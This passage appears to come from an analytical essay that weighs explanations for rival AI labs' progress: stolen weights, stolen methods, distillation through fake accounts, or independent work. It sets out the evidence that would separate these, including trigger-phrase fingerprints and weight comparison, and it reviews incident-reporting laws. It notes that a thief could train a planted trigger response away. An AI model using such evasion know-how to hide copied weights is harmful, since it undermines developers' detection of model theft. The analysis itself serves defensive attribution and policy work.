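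China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. This response defends the practice more than it denies in detail that the companies did it. Anthropic agrees that distillation is generally legitimate, but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms. Fortune (2026) also found it hard to distinguish theft from standard industry practice.

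The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they gave no direct evidence of state direction. According to CyberScoop, the agencies' position is that the government tacitly encouraged the campaigns. On that account, the campaigns belong at most in the grade of cases that state policy encourages, which is well short of an intelligence service operation.

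The distillation campaigns are mild evidence that these companies did not have the weights. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that had the new model's weights could have run it on its own machines, without fake accounts or resellers. An intelligence service could still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself, but then the weights did not produce MiniMax's progress, so that progress is not evidence of the theft.

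### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The competing explanations for a rival's progress should leave different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A response to a secret trigger phrase, published weights that closely match the original's, or records of a large transfer |
| Stolen methods | The same unpublished design choices or coding errors, together with contact between the rival and an insider |
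| Distillation | Coordinated accounts, followed by gains in the abilities that their queries targeted |
| Published work or independent discovery | Earlier papers, dated records of failed experiments, or outsiders who reproduce the result from public information |

Banerjee describes how a developer can train its model to give a distinctive response to a secret trigger phrase, then enter that phrase into a model it suspects is a copy. This requires access to the suspected copy, and a thief could try to train the response away. Mensch's mention of a watermark suggests that Mistral had some means of recognising its own model.

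Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which makes another test possible. An American developer could compare the weights of Kimi K3 with those of its own models. A lightly altered copy should closely resemble the original, while a model that Moonshot trained from scratch on Claude's answers should not. The public accusations against Moonshot have concerned distillation, which means training on another model's answers. A match would be very strong evidence of theft, but the lack of one would rule out theft only for the published model, and an intelligence service has no reason to publish weights it has stolen.

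Private companies hold much of the evidence for the other explanations. DeepSeek could make a good case for independent discovery by letting an outside examiner see its records of failed experiments. Anthropic could better support its claim about distillation by training two small models, one with the kinds of answers it saw the accounts collect and one without, and publishing the difference.

Incident-reporting laws could help reveal thefts that a company detects and hides. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. But the law counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company would probably not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its weights and quietly run them. Anthropic's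 *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not it caused death or injury.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm, such as deaths or disrupted infrastructure, but companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including the exfiltration of its weights, within five days of learning of them. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these providers since August 2026.

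None of these duties makes a report public. California exempts its reports from public-records law and plans to release only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027. Officials could therefore know about a theft that has not been made public.

Reporting duties also can't reveal a theft that the company has missed. In the invented example, suppose that a law requiring full public disclosure cut *v*, the chance that a detected theft stays secret, from 50 to 10 per cent. If *u*, the chance that the company misses a theft, stayed at 60 per cent, the chance of a theft staying hidden would fall only from 80 to 64 per cent. If no theft then became public, the estimate would fall to 6.6 per cent instead of 8.2. Better monitoring of the servers that hold the weights would do more, because it would reduce *u* and allow companies to report more thefts.
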